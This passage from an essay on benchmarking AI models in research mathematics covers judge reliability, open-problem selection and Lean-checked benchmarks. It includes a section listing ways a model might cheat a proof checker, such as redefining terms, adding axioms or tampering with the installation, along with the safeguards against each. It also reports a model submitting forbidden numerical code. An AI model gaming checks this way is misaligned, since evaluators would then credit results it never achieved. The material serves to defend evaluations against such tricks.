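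These results fit Vossler and colleagues' argument that right-or-wrong verdicts can support a ranking when finer grades cannot. Their experiments also show that ordinary margins of error can badly understate the uncertainty. Two fairly weak judges graded 19 models' answers to olympiad-level problems as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their ranking correlated at about 0.76 with the one they produced when they could see reference answers. But the 95% ranges from a Bradley-Terry model contained a model's reference rank only 46% of the time, and those from a bootstrap 54%. Allowing for judges possibly treating some models more leniently than others raised this to 72%, and a larger allowance raised it to 90%.

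### Other judges, and the same judge again

Outside mathematics, Han and Kim tested more directly how changing the judge affects a ranking. They ranked nine systems with each of their five judges and compared each result with the ranking from users' votes. With Haiku 4.5 or Flash-Lite as the judge, τ was 0.89, meaning that 2 of the 36 pairs of systems were in a different order. It was 0.67 (6 pairs) with Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 (15 pairs) with GPT-6 Luna. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its low agreement with the votes. The votes record what users liked, so a ranking that differs from theirs is not necessarily wrong.

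One safeguard is to accept a conclusion only if a second judge from another developer agrees. Han and Kim tried this on 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes showed a clear winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked that winner in 22 pairs and got the same one wrong, so requiring them to agree didn't remove the error. Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and was right about 7. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree left 8 verdicts, 7 of them right, and no conclusion for the other 15 pairs. Without the human votes, an evaluator couldn't tell which of these situations applied.

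Collecting more verdicts from a badly aligned judge didn't help either. Haiku and Flash-Lite settled on the voters' order in 22 of the 23 pairs with only 25 verdicts per pair. Luna failed to settle on that order in 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

Even first place can depend on the judge. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges each ranked five models on MT-Bench, and three different models came first. On MindEval, another benchmark, only the weakest judge picked a different winner.

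A judge may also give different verdicts when it is run again on the same input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran the same judges repeatedly with settings meant to remove randomness. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%, enough to change which models reached the top of its ranking. Depending on the benchmark, between 2 and 7 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be statistically meaningful. This limit would remain even with a perfectly consistent judge, because it comes from the number of questions.

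A judge that is consistent on easy problems won't necessarily be consistent on hard ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 16 judges changed their verdict when the order of the two answers was reversed. Three judges did so at least 2.4 times as often on a harder benchmark as on an easier one, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 0.6 times as often. How judges perform on school mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to how they would behave on research problems.

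### When a few results decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many results they would have to remove to change a leaderboard's winner. They estimated how much each result affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential results and recomputed the ratings. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

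In both votes, the second-place model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. In a Bradley-Terry model, unexpected results affect ratings the most. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win raises its rating in proportion to 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and a loss lowers it in proportion to 0.95, so one loss cancels 19 wins.

| Data set | Who judged | Results removed to change first place |
|---|---|---|
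| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 (0.02%) |
| Chatbot Arena | a model | 9 of 49,938 (0.02%) |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) |
| MT-Bench | a model | 40 of 2,400 (1.7%) |
| MT-Bench | people | 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) |

This is a worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the winner, so the result mainly shows how narrow the lead was. Basketball ratings are almost as sensitive, and sensitivity does not differ consistently between human and model judges. Huang and colleagues think MT-Bench is less sensitive because its questions were carefully designed and its human judges were experts.

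In the refutation trial, the strong four's survival rates differ by only about one percentage point, or two or three of the 227 episodes each of them played. An adjudicator who decided three disputes differently could probably change their order.

### What it would take to separate the best models

The questions in the refutation trial were saturated from the start by the standard set in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026). A study meant to rank frontier models would need questions that those models fail about half the time.

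The rating formula shows how much this matters. Suppose one model is 72 Elo points better than another. On easy questions this could mean success rates of 97% and 98%, and on harder ones 50% and 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions each model must answer is about

7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates.

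| Difficulty | Success rates | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, as in the refutation trial | 97% and 98% | 3,800 |
| Medium | 50% and 60% | 380 |
| Very hard, as in OpenProblemBench | 6% and 8.8% | 1,350 |

The trial had 271 questions and OpenProblemBench has 82. If the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, somewhat fewer questions than the table suggests would be enough. Each model should also attempt each question several times, because the set of problems Qwen solved changed between runs.

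The study would have to publish the ranking under each of several judges from different developers and measure how often those judges err. Li and colleagues recommend that experts check a sample of solutions without knowing which model wrote them. They recommend including solutions with unanimous verdicts, solutions with split verdicts and solutions that every judge rejected. The sample should be large enough to estimate the judges' error rates separately for each leading model, since the rates may differ between models. In a refutation trial, it should also include answers that the author accepted.

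Finally, the ranking needs to be compared with an outside measure on which the best models clearly differ, such as scores on new problems with private answer keys, and the comparison should leave out the weak models. Four models are too few, because two unrelated rankings of four have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly and a 1 in 6 chance of differing by at most one swap of neighbours. With six models, there is less than a 3% chance that two unrelated rankings disagree on at most 2 of the 15 pairs, so that much agreement would be good evidence that the ranking reflects ability.

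## Choosing problems that nobody has answered

Most problems that still separate the best models are unsolved, so whoever picks them can't use the answer to check whether the question makes sense. A problem that seems unanswered is usable only if it is well-posed, nobody has in fact answered it, somebody would care about the answer, and people or programs would recognise a right answer.

Many problems listed as open are poor choices. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini models, on the 700 problems then marked open on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's built-in checker passed 212 answers, and that mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of them. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős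 had in mind, and eight of the 13 problems already had a solution.

### Whether the question is sound and still open

The other 50 correct answers solved a misread or misstated problem, often because Aletheia's prompt left out a convention that the website explained. For example, "convolution" can mean either of two standard operations. Both compute the nth term of a new sequence by adding up products of terms from two sequences, but the positions of the two terms add up to n in an additive convolution and multiply to n in a Dirichlet convolution. Mixing them up gives a different problem, often a trivial one.

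Some of the mistakes were older than the website. Bloom had accurately copied problem 75 from a paper in which Erdős misstated his own question. Aletheia's solution to the printed version didn't count, although it was correct and not trivial.

A badly stated problem can also stay partly open after someone has answered it. Part of Erdős problem 741 concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, which is the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set as N grows. If that share keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, the set has an upper density of 2/3, a lower density of 1/3 and no exact density. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI agent proved the statement for upper density and disproved it for exact density. The website marks the problem as solved, but the version with lower density is still open.

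Establishing that nobody has answered a question is even harder. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper settles Erdős problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had posed it. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. A search for papers that mention the problem would miss all three answers.

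On Bloom's website, "open" means roughly that at least one mathematician searched online for a solution and didn't find one. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems that had no recorded solution but for which the model found a published one. Feng and colleagues found that checking the literature and the problems' intended meaning took longer than checking the mathematics. During that work, their count of new solutions fell from nine to five, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) now puts it at four.

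Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, use more careful labels. They collected 12,151 problem records and marked 46% of them "unassessed", mostly because the source did not state whether the problem was still open. They marked 51% "open", but that label repeats what the source claimed on a given date, and nobody checked each problem. When they re-reviewed an early 90-problem version of their benchmark, they found one problem whose answer was already in the literature and four "open" problems that someone had solved in 2026.

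### Whether anyone would care, and how anyone would know

Even a sound, open problem may not be worth solving. DeepMind's experts judged that none of Aletheia's five new solutions amounted to a research paper, and that some were at the level of an exercise for graduate students. Bloom chose the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős so that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* quotes him on another set of open problems, where he accepts problems "of interest to at least some mathematicians". He calls this the best one can realistically hope for, because tastes differ so much.

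In industry and medicine, it is easier to say why a problem matters but harder to say what would count as solving it. The company Apodex faced this difficulty when it chose problems for TRACES, a benchmark it released in August 2026. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Apodex Discovery* that they surveyed 561 industries, collected 423 valuable problems and kept 20. The solution could be unknown, but each problem needed a criterion for objectively recognising, verifying or falsifying a proposed one. This requirement excluded any problem that only unstructured expert opinion could settle, such as what a good hospital should feel like to its patients.

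One of the 20 problems is to design capsids, the protein shells of a virus that doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. Wang and colleagues divided it into four tasks: predicting whether a shell is viable, predicting which tissue it will reach, reconstructing its shape, and designing new ones. The aim is to help patients, but confirming that could take years, so the grader can instead use laboratory measurements that the AI system has not seen. A shell that does well on these may still fail in patients. The criterion therefore makes the problem gradable partly by replacing it with a related problem that is easier to measure.

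### From three million questions to 500

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) takes its problems from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The team started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites and filtered them in three stages.

| Filter | What a question needed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | at least two years old, no answers at all, enough views and votes for its site, and among the site's top 10% of unanswered questions by votes | 33,916 |
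| Models | clear, solvable in principle, objectively answerable and hard | 7,685 |
| People | not a duplicate, nearly trivial or off-topic, and among the best on its site | 500 |

In the model stage, GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and o4-mini then assessed the question and the attempt together, three times for each criterion. A question passed only if o4-mini judged it clear, solvable and objective every time. On average, o4-mini also had to estimate at most a 40% chance that GPT-4o was right and at most a 70% chance that an expert could solve the question.

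The questions range from open-ended proofs to naming a science fiction book from a partly remembered plot. The person who asked about the book will probably recognise the right title. Votes and views are good evidence that people want an answer, but weaker evidence that a question is difficult. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have gone unanswered for lack of attention, and that a model with web search might settle them quickly. After filtering, the average estimated chance that an expert could solve a question fell from 78% to 32%, but o4-mini produced these estimates and the filter selected questions with low ones.

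### Whether models validate better than they answer

Nie and colleagues built validators, model judges that run a series of checks, to screen answers to these questions. They tested the validators on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark whose answer key they hid from the validators. As models became stronger, their ability to validate answers grew faster than their ability to produce them. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly but gave the right verdict on 65% of other models' answers.

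These two percentages are not really comparable, because a random guess at an open-ended answer is almost always wrong, while a random verdict is right half the time. The published rates in the main comparison of validators also imply that only 65 of the 500 answers were right. A validator that rejected everything would therefore have been 87% accurate, compared with 85.4% for the most accurate one that Nie and colleagues built.

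That validator was still useful, because it raised the share of right answers from 13% to 40% (16 of the 40 it passed). But it also rejected 49 of the 65 right answers. Making validators stricter did not reliably help. When o3 repeated each check five times instead of three, fewer right answers passed, and they made up a smaller share of all the answers that passed.

For UQ itself, Nie and colleagues used o3 with three repetitions. The model first guessed the question from the answer and compared its guess with the real question. It then looked for errors of fact and logic, and finally judged whether the answer was correct and complete. An answer had to pass every time. On Humanity's Last Exam, 31% of the answers that passed were right, and about 11% of wrong answers passed.

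OpenAI's o3-pro had the highest pass rate on the unsolved questions, at 15%, followed by o3 at 9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 5%. If wrong answers pass as often on UQ as on Humanity's Last Exam, a model that solved nothing could have a pass rate of 11%. The pass rates alone are therefore almost no evidence that a model solved anything.

At least one answer passed the validators for 144 of the 500 questions. By 22 September 2025, experts and some of the people who asked the questions had checked 91 of these and confirmed an answer to ten, or 11%. Six of the ten were in mathematics, and one was about old computers. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validators missed because they did not search the web.

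The true share of right answers could be higher, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, and the hard cases were still undecided. The share would be 7% if none of the remaining 53 questions had a right answer and 44% if all of them did. The ranking of the models was also uncertain. On Humanity's Last Exam, four models came first depending on which of six validators graded the answers. UQ's public website therefore ranks models only by the answers that people have confirmed.

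### Problems that have no solution

UQ relied on a model to detect badly stated questions. In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this when they aren't specifically asked to look for flaws. They had paid mathematicians to write new problems for a benchmark, and kept 99 submissions that they had rejected as contradictory, incomplete or without a unique answer. A model earned credit only if it explained that the problem had no definite answer as written. It got no credit for giving a number or for declining to answer without engaging with the mathematics.

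Such flaws are easy to overlook. One sound problem from an easier part of the benchmark asks for f(1), where f is a polynomial with f(x + 1) = 2f(x) − 5x and f(f(x)) = 25x + 30. The only polynomial that satisfies the first equation is f(x) = 5x + 5, which also satisfies the second, so the answer is 10. If a typing error had changed the 30 to 31, no polynomial would satisfy both equations, but a solver who used only the first would still answer 10.

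The table shows how often five models diagnosed the flawed problems and how often they solved the benchmark's 340 hardest sound ones, averaged over three tries.

| Model | Flawed problems diagnosed | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 8.0% |

No model diagnosed even half of the flaws, and the best at diagnosis was among the weaker solvers. More computing helped only with solving. When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned harder and for longer, the share of hard problems it solved in at least one of three tries rose from 19% to 30%, but the share of flawed problems it diagnosed fell from 61% to 56%.

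These models are about a year old, and newer ones may be better at this. The score also doesn't measure false alarms. All 99 problems are flawed, so a model that rejected every problem would get full marks. That model would fail the sound problems, so reading the two columns together partly guards against this. A direct test would mix sound and flawed problems and count the false alarms. o4-mini had an easier task in UQ's filter, where it was asked outright whether each question was clear, but *Soohak* is a good reason to have people check as well.

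### Successes without a count of attempts

Even with sound problems, a list of solved ones can mislead. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 open problems on any one attempt, and that attempts are independent. A laboratory that tries every problem once should expect one solution. A laboratory that runs the same model 50 times on every problem should expect

100 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 39.5

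solutions. If both announce only the problems they solved, the second appears to have a model about 40 times as good.

The number of problems attempted matters just as much. Aletheia's success rate can vary widely depending on which results count as successes and which problems are included in the total.

| Successes counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 63 technically correct answers | 200 graded answers | 31.5% |
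| 13 answers to the intended problem | 200 graded answers | 6.5% |
| 13 answers to the intended problem | 700 problems attempted | 1.9% |
| 5 new full or partial solutions | 700 problems attempted | 0.7% |

Feng and colleagues published the failures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) writes that most public evidence about AI and research mathematics was not gathered under controlled conditions, and that "successes are announced and failures are not". Reports also often omit the number of attempts, the computing used, the amount of human help and the overlap with earlier literature. He cites First Proof as an example of a controlled assessment. Its contributors have solved the problems but never posted the solutions.

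Adamczewski and Bloom turn these complaints into requirements for their benchmark. A fair test should set its problems in advance and report every result, including the failures. It should disclose the cost, the number of attempts and any human guidance. It should also establish how much of a solution was already in the literature. They add a fifth point to Tao's four, that different models should attempt the same problems under the same conditions.

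Their results show why cost belongs on the list. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in its official run, which cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI then made many more attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total to five solved problems for more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 each. An announcement of five solutions would be true but would hide that the last three cost far more than the first two.

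Prior literature is the hardest of these points to satisfy. If a problem really is open, a model can't copy a complete published solution. But a proof can also combine known results in a small new way, and experts may need some time to decide how much of it is new. Lists compiled from announcements have all these weaknesses. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which collects claims about open problems from AI-assisted papers, warns readers not to treat its list as a definitive count of problems that AI has solved.

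### When the problems get solved

A benchmark of open problems becomes less useful as people and models solve them. Once a solution is public, later models may have it in their training data. Epoch AI therefore records who solved each problem in FrontierMath Erdős and when, so that it can exclude those solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

This is fair to the newer model but uninformative about the older one. The 17 problems solved by late October 2026 include all five that GPT-6 Astra solved, so its score on the remaining 51 falls from 3% to zero. The same will happen to any model whose solutions are public before its successor's training ends. The benchmark can then show that the successor solved something new, but not how much better it is than the older model. The remaining problems also tend to be harder, so a model can score lower without being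 weaker.

Nie and colleagues plan to replace solved questions with others from the pool of more than 7,000 that passed their model filter. This keeps UQ at the same size, but scores from different editions are comparable only on the questions those editions share.

Yao and colleagues keep solved problems and use them for a different test. They collected 110 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved, and tested whether models could rediscover the solutions. Comparing the date of a solution with a model's training cutoff is not enough to make this test fair. For 55 of the 110 problems, the published solution credits an AI system with the main idea, and a newer model from the same developer may in effect have been exposed to it. They therefore also report scores that exclude such problems. Of the 40 problems in their main experiment, this leaves 15 for OpenAI's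 models with training data up to June 2026, and 30 for Anthropic's.

A solved problem that stays on the list mainly tests the search ability of any model with a browser. The best of seven models, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 7 of the 40 results without web access and 27 with it. Across all models, in 167 of the 181 successes with live web access, the model had fetched a page containing a solution. Erdős problem 152 is typical. No model solved it in 28 attempts without the live web, but 11 of 14 attempts with it succeeded, each after the model had opened a page that links to the published proof.

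## Open problems whose solutions a machine can check

A benchmark of open problems does not need model judges or expert readers if a program can check the solutions. The benchmark can include only problems whose solution is an object, such as a grid of numbers, with properties that a program can test. Alternatively, it can state each problem in the language of a proof assistant and accept any proof or disproof that the assistant verifies. Testing objects is simpler, but formal proof covers far more of mathematics.

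### Objects that are hard to find and easy to check

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of problems whose solutions are mathematical objects. One problem concerns difference triangle sets, which are used in coding and communications. The rows 0, 1, 6 and 0, 3, 7 form a small example because the differences within the first row are 1, 5 and 6, those within the second are 3, 4 and 7, and no difference appears twice. The aim is to keep the largest entry small, and 7 is the smallest possible for two rows of three numbers. A largest entry of 6 would require the six differences to be the numbers from 1 to 6, which add up to 21. But the largest difference in each row is the sum of the other two, so the six differences must add up to an even number.

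HorizonMath includes a problem that asks for seven rows of six whole numbers, where no difference between two numbers in the same row is repeated anywhere in the array. Each row has 15 differences, so the array has 105, and its largest entry must be at least 105. The best published array has a largest entry of 112, and a model solves the problem by finding one whose largest entry is 111 or less. A program can check an array by doing 105 subtractions and looking for repeats, but to find one, a model has to search an enormous number of arrays or have an idea that makes most of the search unnecessary. If no such array exists, the problem has no solution, and a model that proved this would get no credit because the program can only check arrays.

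Wang and colleagues now count 113 problems in the benchmark, while Adamczewski and Bloom give 101, probably from an earlier version. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning effort, has the best score in the current paper, with 13 problems solved (11.5%). However, seven of those were among the ten problems that already had solutions and were included for calibration. Sol therefore solved 6 of the 103 unsolved problems, or 5.8%. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three of the same six, and experts have confirmed all six solutions.

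### What agreement to 20 digits proves

In most HorizonMath problems, the object is a formula. For example, an integral that comes up in a calculation with spinors, which physicists use to describe electrons, is about 1.77425, but its source gave no exact expression for it. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A program computes the integral and the formula separately and accepts the formula if they agree to 20 digits, or to fewer if the reference value is less precise. These two agree to 140.

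Comparing digits can prove a formula wrong but can't fully prove it right. The number e^(π√163) agrees with 262,537,412,640,768,744 to about 30 significant digits, yet it isn't a whole number. A match is weaker evidence when the formula has many adjustable parts, because their values can simply encode the constant's digits. For example, if a, b and c can be any whole numbers of up to ten digits, some choice of them will make a + b√2 + cπ match almost any constant of ordinary size to about 20 decimal places.

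GPT-5.4 Pro's formula contains only small whole numbers, so agreement to 140 digits is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Wang and colleagues also print a derivation, which, unlike matching digits, can prove that the two expressions are equal. They call formulas with only numerical support strong conjectures.

A more practical weakness is that a model can match the digits without finding a formula, by submitting code that computes the integral numerically. HorizonMath forbids this and uses a language model to check solutions for violations. This judge rejected 50 numerically correct solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in OpenAI's coding tool Codex and got credit for only ten. HorizonMath's scores therefore depend heavily on a model judge, although spotting a forbidden operation in a few lines of code is much easier than judging a proof.

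### A separate program for every problem

FrontierMath: Open Problems has a custom checking program for each problem. Epoch AI expanded it to 50 problems in July 2026 and has since removed one. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The rows + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − + form a Hadamard matrix of order 4. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every multiple of 4, and 668 was the smallest multiple for which nobody had found one. A program can check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

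Other programs are much harder to write. Epoch AI tests them on variants of the problems that have known solutions, but it still removed two problems in July because their programs might have missed correct solutions. It dropped another because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough for the program to check exists. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a program could accept. It also allows programs that establish less than a full proof. For example, a model might show that it has a new factoring method by factoring certain large numbers faster than experts think possible with existing methods. This would be strong evidence of a breakthrough but wouldn't prove that the method always works.

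Epoch AI retires a problem once someone has solved it, so it reports individual solutions rather than percentage scores. In August it provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited three people and Claude with the solution. A day earlier it had credited another solution to people, because the solvers said they couldn't clearly separate their own reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases. A program can check a solution, but Epoch AI has to rely on the solvers' accounts to decide who found it.

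One of the problems amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to the standard sphere in the stricter sense used in calculus. When Epoch AI chose the problem, mathematicians had no consensus on whether a counterexample existed. In December 2026, OpenAI posted a counterexample with a Lean proof that passed the check, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

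### Conjectures from an encyclopedia of sequences

Most open problems can't be solved by finding a single object. In both {3, 5, 6, 7} and {1, 2, 4, 8}, for example, every subset has a different sum, but the first set has a smaller largest number. In 1931 Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. A program can check any single set, and earlier constructions had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. But no single set can show that the fraction can be made as small as one likes, which would disprove the conjecture. That takes an argument about infinitely many sets, which GPT-6 Astra found in 2026.

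A benchmark can include open conjectures by stating each one in Lean and asking for a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. Unlike the search for a better difference triangle set, which may have no solution, this task has one whether the conjecture is true or false, unless Lean's axioms can neither prove nor disprove it.

Adamczewski (2026, *OEIS Open*) tried this in August on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of number sequences and observations about them. Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind had prepared the statements. They started with 2,649 open conjectures and had Gemini choose 500 that seemed interesting and suitable but not famous. A Gemini-based agent then translated these into Lean, and eight were excluded for technical reasons.

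With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 conjectures (30%), while GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. DeepMind's more elaborate AlphaProof Nexus had settled 44 (9%). On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a budget of $200 each, Claude Fable 5 settled 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol settled 43%. Success rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

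Opus's solutions cost $10 on average and at most $47, excluding failed attempts. If all 345 failed attempts ran to the $50 limit, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per solution. That is still very cheap for a new theorem, but many of these theorems may interest almost nobody. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures, and 47% of all the conjectures concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no outside links or references.

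### Sixty-eight conjectures that mathematicians care about

FrontierMath Erdős followed in September with 68 conjectures that Bloom had selected from 652 open problems on his website. They come from 65 problems, because two problems have several parts. One of these two asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a conjecture for each number. A model that found the answer could settle all three conjectures, more than any model settled at launch.

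Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, or 3%. The other four, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, settled none. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had settled more than 40% of the OEIS sample with a smaller budget, so a problem's being open is a very poor guide to its difficulty.

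Astra also disproved Erdős's conjecture about subset sums in the official run, but the result didn't count. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the test software charged it about half the eventual rate. At the eventual rate, the solution cost $405. The table shows every conjecture that Astra settled, in the official run or in the later attempts with larger budgets.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
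|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 (subset sums) | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra tried 56 of the other 63 conjectures two to five times each and settled none in 172 attempts. Its results are much steadier than those in OpenProblemBench, where a second run by the same model solved a different set of problems. Astra settled two conjectures every time and nearly all the others never. If every conjecture had the same small chance of success on each attempt, the successes would be spread over many conjectures. Repeated attempts therefore help only with the few conjectures near the limit of Astra's ability.

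### A formal statement that says the wrong thing

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement it was given. It can't check that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. With different letters, it reads

∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ.

Fermat's Last Theorem could be written in Lean as the claim that xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ when x, y, z and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false and its negation has a one-line proof. A benchmark that accepted disproofs would credit a model with refuting the theorem. Requiring x and y to be positive fixes the statement.

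Errors can also make a conjecture trivially true. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, because none of them are negative. Suppose someone conjectures that one sequence of natural numbers, f, never falls below another, g, and writes this as f(n) − g(n) ≥ 0. The formal statement is true for any two such sequences.

Such errors inflate scores because a faulty statement is usually easier to settle than the intended one. They should therefore be more common among the solved conjectures than in the whole set. Tsoukalas and colleagues reviewed all 44 conjectures their system had settled and found no faulty statements. If those 44 are typical, fewer than about 7% of solved OEIS conjectures are faulty. Adamczewski did not check the rest and expects some to be wrong. The risk is fairly low for this benchmark because its conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations.

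The statements in FrontierMath Erdős are more complicated but fewer, so a person could read them. Fifty of them came from Formal Conjectures, an open library maintained by Google DeepMind. Where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that represented it best. An automatic system wrote the other 18, and Bloom compared each with the original problem.

### Stopping a model from cheating the checker

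A model that can't prove a conjecture may try to make the checker accept something else. To prevent this, FrontierMath Erdős uses Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean. Comparator has its own trusted copy of each conjecture.

| Possible trick | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Prove an easier theorem that looks similar | The submitted statement must be identical to the trusted copy |
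| Redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial | Every definition the statement uses must also be identical |
| Declare the conjecture to be an axiom | The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Switch off Lean's checks | Comparator replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step |
| Tamper with the Lean installation | The model works in a separate environment, and only its source text leaves it |

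These precautions have a small effect on scores. *OEIS Open* used an older checker called SafeVerify. When Adamczewski rechecked Opus's submissions with Comparator, Opus's total fell from 147 to 144. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect, but accepted two proofs that had made SafeVerify run out of time or memory.

The kernel could still contain an error. The Xena Project notes that Lean has had a soundness bug (one that could let it accept a false proof) and may have others. Checking proofs with a second, independently written kernel provides some protection, because a false proof would have to get past both.

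### What a passed check establishes

The Xena Project, a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, recommends asking four questions before treating a result as "checked in Lean". The first two are whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper and whether the code compiles. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, the other two are whether the proof uses only the stated axioms and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. Artificial Wasteland applied these questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

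The same gap appears in more important work. In about 38 of the 290 cases where OpenAI published Lean code with its October manuscripts, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but readers could easily assume so if they knew only that the paper came with Lean code.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a further gap, between a Lean proof and the written proof it is supposed to verify. A model that translates a faulty argument into Lean can repair or replace the bad step until Lean accepts the result. The theorem is then true, but the written argument is still wrong. They argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof it accompanied. This is a good reason to compare the two versions when using Lean to referee a paper.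 This gap doesn't affect FrontierMath Erdős, which grades only the Lean proof.

Even a correct statement may be hard to read. The faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem takes only two lines because Mathlib, Lean's main library, already defines powers and natural numbers. But a recent Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't contain. A reader has to check all of them to be sure the statement means what it should.

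### Whether formal proof is too narrow and too much work

Marro and colleagues object that formal proof covers too little of mathematics and needs too much human effort. Until recently, the effort alone was a decisive objection. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) recalls a rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took forty hours.

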